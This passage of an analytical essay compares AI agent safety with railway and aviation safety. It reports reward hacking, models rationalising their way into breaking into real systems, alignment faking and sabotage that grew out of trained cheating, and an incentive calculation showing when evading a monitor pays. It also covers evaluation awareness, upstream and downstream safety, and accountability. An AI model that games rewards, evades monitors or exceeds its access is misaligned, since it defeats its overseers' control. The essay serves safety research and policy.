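A reading may change because the model misunderstood its task, because training rewarded a bad habit, or because the model is pursuing an aim that the safeguard obstructs, so the change alone is not enough to establish hostile intent.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) provides the best evidence for misunderstanding. It compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better in tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose made them worse.

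This finding may be compatible with the Fable 5.2 result, although it seems to contradict it, because the sentence added in that experiment mentioned agent behaviour and so also gave a clue to the test's purpose. Fable 5.2 is also newer than most models and may differ from the six.

If a failure comes from ordinary error, the usual transport remedies should work. An agent could restate its task before starting, as pilots read back a controller's instructions. A second track circuit would help if it failed independently of the first. A designer could judge a bulkhead by its average performance, since errors aren't aimed at the weakest compartment.

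A model's errors are more suspicious when they nearly always help it finish its task, because ordinary errors should sometimes make the task harder, as they did in Hsu and Arnesen's tests. The Claude models that broke into real systems had explained away evidence that the systems were real, which was convenient for completing their assignment. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training for reward can favour such convenient reasoning even when nobody scores the reasoning itself.

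Baum's wider argument is about incentives. Suppose an agent earns one point for each finished job. It finishes 40% of jobs if it obeys the safety rules and 90% if it breaks them. A monitor catches a share d of the violations, and each one it catches costs two points. The average scores are then

obeying: 0.4

breaking the rules: 0.9 − 2d

Breaking the rules scores better than following them whenever the monitor catches fewer than 25% of violations. A kind of violation that it catches 40% of the time scores 0.1 on average, so training discourages it. But a kind that it catches 10% of the time scores 0.7, so training encourages it. Even if the penalty were doubled, that kind would score 0.5, which is still more than following the rules. Because training strengthens whatever has scored well, more training can make the agent less safe even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone.

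Google's run fits this explanation well, since the model's writing changed after it was penalised. A railway would get a similar result if it paid technicians for fewer alarms. They might adjust the track circuits until the alarms stopped, and some circuits would then fail to detect trains. Google's answer is to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. This resembles the FAA's leniency towards pilots who report their own mistakes, because in both cases the supervisor gives up a chance to punish to keep a source of information. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers remove the cause instead of only the symptom.

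A bulkhead is less exposed to this problem than a detector, as long as the bulkhead stays the same during training and the agent gets no reward for passing through it. But if an agent gets many attempts and sometimes scores better by leaving its compartment, training can teach it to get out.

The evidence for strategic aims is more mixed. *Why do models task game* reports that one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, changed how often it exploited its tasks depending on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability. This rules out a crude habit, but a model aiming only for a good score would also adjust its behaviour to the grader. Hubinger (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers taught a model ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming exercises. The model learned to cheat and also began to fake good behaviour, reason about malicious goals and attempt sabotage, including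 in the code for the research itself. The experiment shows that broader bad aims can grow out of cheating, although the researchers had deliberately set up the conditions for cheating.

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, doubts that recent incidents show models with coherent long-term plans. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says that current models seem mostly to seek reward or a grader's approval, but that a model with a lasting aim of its own could look exactly the same.

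A detector for a strategic model should not depend on the model's cooperation. A track circuit detects a train because the axles connect the rails, whatever the driver wants, whereas a chain of thought is more like a driver reporting the train's position by radio. Bulkheads would have to withstand the worst breach the model could cause, because the model would choose that one. A controller would have to allow only actions that are safe even if the model's reports are false.

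A model's behaviour may not reveal whether it made an error or acted strategically, so the developer has to decide which misjudgement would be worse. Mistaking an error for strategy may lead the developer to add expensive barriers where a clearer instruction would have been enough. A developer who makes the opposite mistake may clarify the instructions, see the test scores improve and release a model that has only become better at recognising tests. This second mistake seems much more dangerous when the agent has access to a power grid, but not when it sorts photographs.

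### Upstream and downstream safety

A signalling engineer knows which junction an interlocking will protect, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything people will do with it. People may use the same model for work on photographs and on a power grid.

McDermid, Jia and Habli, safety researchers at the University of York, divide AI safety into two parts in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which examines a system in the setting where people use it. A humanoid robot in a care home, for example, must limit the force with which it touches frail residents. In a factory, the most important control may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach it. Upstream safety covers what the general model could do in any setting, such as help with a cyber-attack, and the training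 and filters its developer adds.

Even an electric motor is difficult to judge without knowing how it will be used. One car may have a motor at each wheel and another a single motor on the rear axle, and engineers who want to approve the motor by itself have to consider every such arrangement. Standards of success also differ. Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours, while attempts to bypass a model's safeguards have succeeded tens of per cent of the time in upstream tests. McDermid and colleagues say that this rate looks very far from acceptable, but that whether it is acceptable depends on how the model is used.

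They suggest connecting the two kinds of work through a method called HAZOP, in which engineers use prompt words to think of ways a process could deviate from its purpose. The words were developed for things like the flow in a pipe, but they also work for agents:

| Prompt | An agent that pays refunds | An agent that transfers prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A customer with a valid return gets nothing | A patient's medicine disappears from the list |
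| Commission | A customer who returned nothing gets paid | A cancelled prescription becomes active again |
| Too much | The refund exceeds the price | The dose is ten times too high |
| Other than | The money goes to the wrong card | The patient gets someone else's medicine |

The same weakness in a model could cause the failures in either column, but a pharmacist and a shop manager would need very different safeguards. McDermid and colleagues want upstream researchers to describe general weaknesses, such as reward hacking or poor performance in unfamiliar conditions, so that downstream engineers can work out the consequences. For example, an engineer working on a self-driving car that crosses from France into Germany would ask whether the road signs differ in meaning or size. Nobody has yet shown how to do this systematically for general-purpose models, and McDermid and colleagues think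 it would need a good deal of automation.

Some dangers span several uses of AI. If the booking systems for trains, ships and aircraft all failed together, no single transport regulator would be responsible. McDermid and colleagues would give such cases to a national AI regulator and leave, for example, software for planning a ship's voyage to the maritime authority. This division seems sensible, but it assumes that a model stays in the setting it was approved for. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began in a test environment, and a downstream analysis of that environment might not have considered another company's servers.

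### Safety as a property of the whole system

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, emphasise the downstream side much more. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system in use, including the staff, their incentives and the organisation's habits, and that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. The title alludes to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued against blaming car crashes on individual drivers. AUC, the area under a curve, is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.

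One example is a model that American health providers used when choosing patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. But because of inequalities in access to care, Black patients spent less than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but had not seen that choosing costs as the target introduced it. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem.

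Boeing made a related mistake when it argued to regulators that the 737 MAX's flight-control system had already performed well on a military tanker. The MAX version worked differently, and Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences.

Kroll and colleagues accept that good components are necessary, but object to AI safety research that concentrates on alignment (giving a model the right aims), benchmarks and filters, as though a good enough model would make its surroundings safe. The health example strongly supports their argument. Their disaster histories are weaker evidence, because they chose cases that ended badly. They say constant rush and a reluctance to hear bad news are common across the information technology industry. If so, nobody can use these conditions to tell which company will have the next disaster.

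They also reject discussing AI as a disaster in itself, which seems a mistake. A component that looks for ways around its limits affects how the rest of the system has to work. An organisation can't decide how many people should watch an agent, or what they should be able to block, without knowing how the agent is likely to behave.

### Whether a model's conscience can be a layer

On the related question of responsibility, Singhal's *The Conscience Fallacy* (November 2026) argues that a model that "goes rogue" has crossed a boundary set by people who had not anticipated the situation. The model's judgment comes from people who produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles, and other people set the thresholds at which it needs more safeguards. Yet AI companies' safety frameworks, and some laws, describe failure as something the model does, such as evading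 control or undermining its safeguards.

A system can be unsafe even if the model, its most visible component, has good values. The model can refuse a request that looks harmful, but it can't establish what the user will do with the answer or how another program will act on it. Every copy also has the same values, so a flaw in them can appear everywhere at once. When something goes wrong, blaming the model leads developers to retrain it, while the people who gave it access to, for example, a payment system may escape attention.

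Singhal concludes that the frameworks provide security rather than safety. They keep a model inside boundaries its developer chose, but don't show that the remaining risk is acceptable to society. A gun in a locked cabinet is secure, but whether people are safe from guns depends on laws, training and how owners behave.

Others think the model's own aims must be one of the layers. Google DeepMind (2025) proposed two lines of defence against a model with bad aims: training it to have good ones, and using monitoring and access controls in case the training fails. Baum is pessimistic about relying mainly on monitoring, because developers would have to keep improving the monitor while training improved the agent's ability to evade it. With dangerous enough systems, falling behind even once might be unacceptable. Baum would change the training itself so that the agent becomes safer the more it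 is trained.

The best argument for building judgment into an agent is that agents are used in open-ended settings. A gate that checks actions against a list of conditions will miss some harmful ones, but the agent can still use its own judgment in those cases. Railways can rely less on judgment because their lists are much more complete, although they still train and license their drivers.

There is some evidence that developers can build this layer. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from its initial training and from fine-tuning on example answers, not from later training by reward. This result is informal and covers only one family of models, but it suggests that the choice of examples matters. It also fits Singhal's point that people supply much of a model's judgment.

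The layer can still fail where nobody tested it. In Hubinger's experiment, safety training on ordinary chat made the model behave well in chat, but it still behaved badly when working as an agent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use.

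Singhal accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary and disputes only that they are sufficient. Similarly, a railway with good signals still wants conscientious drivers, and it would keep the signals however conscientious its drivers were.

Singhal's complaint that AI companies practise security instead of safety is less convincing, because developers need security methods if a model may respond to its safeguards, for whatever reason. Singhal makes a better point about who decides how much risk is tolerable. ICAO published the target for mid-air collisions, and airlines can't choose a weaker one. Under the frameworks Singhal examines, AI developers select the risks, set the thresholds and judge their own safeguards. Even an honest developer might accept more risk than the people who would be harmed.

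Singhal also wants incident reports to record both what the model did and who made the important decisions. Accident investigators already do this, and it would be easy to copy. A harsher proposal would make developers that keep their methods secret prove that their model did not cause a reported harm. That could be impossible when several companies' models had worked on the same task, and a developer might have to pay for another's mistake. But those developers also hold most of the evidence, so leaving the whole burden of proof on the victim would be unfair too. A court could instead presume that the model caused the harm, but only if the developer refused to hand over its records.
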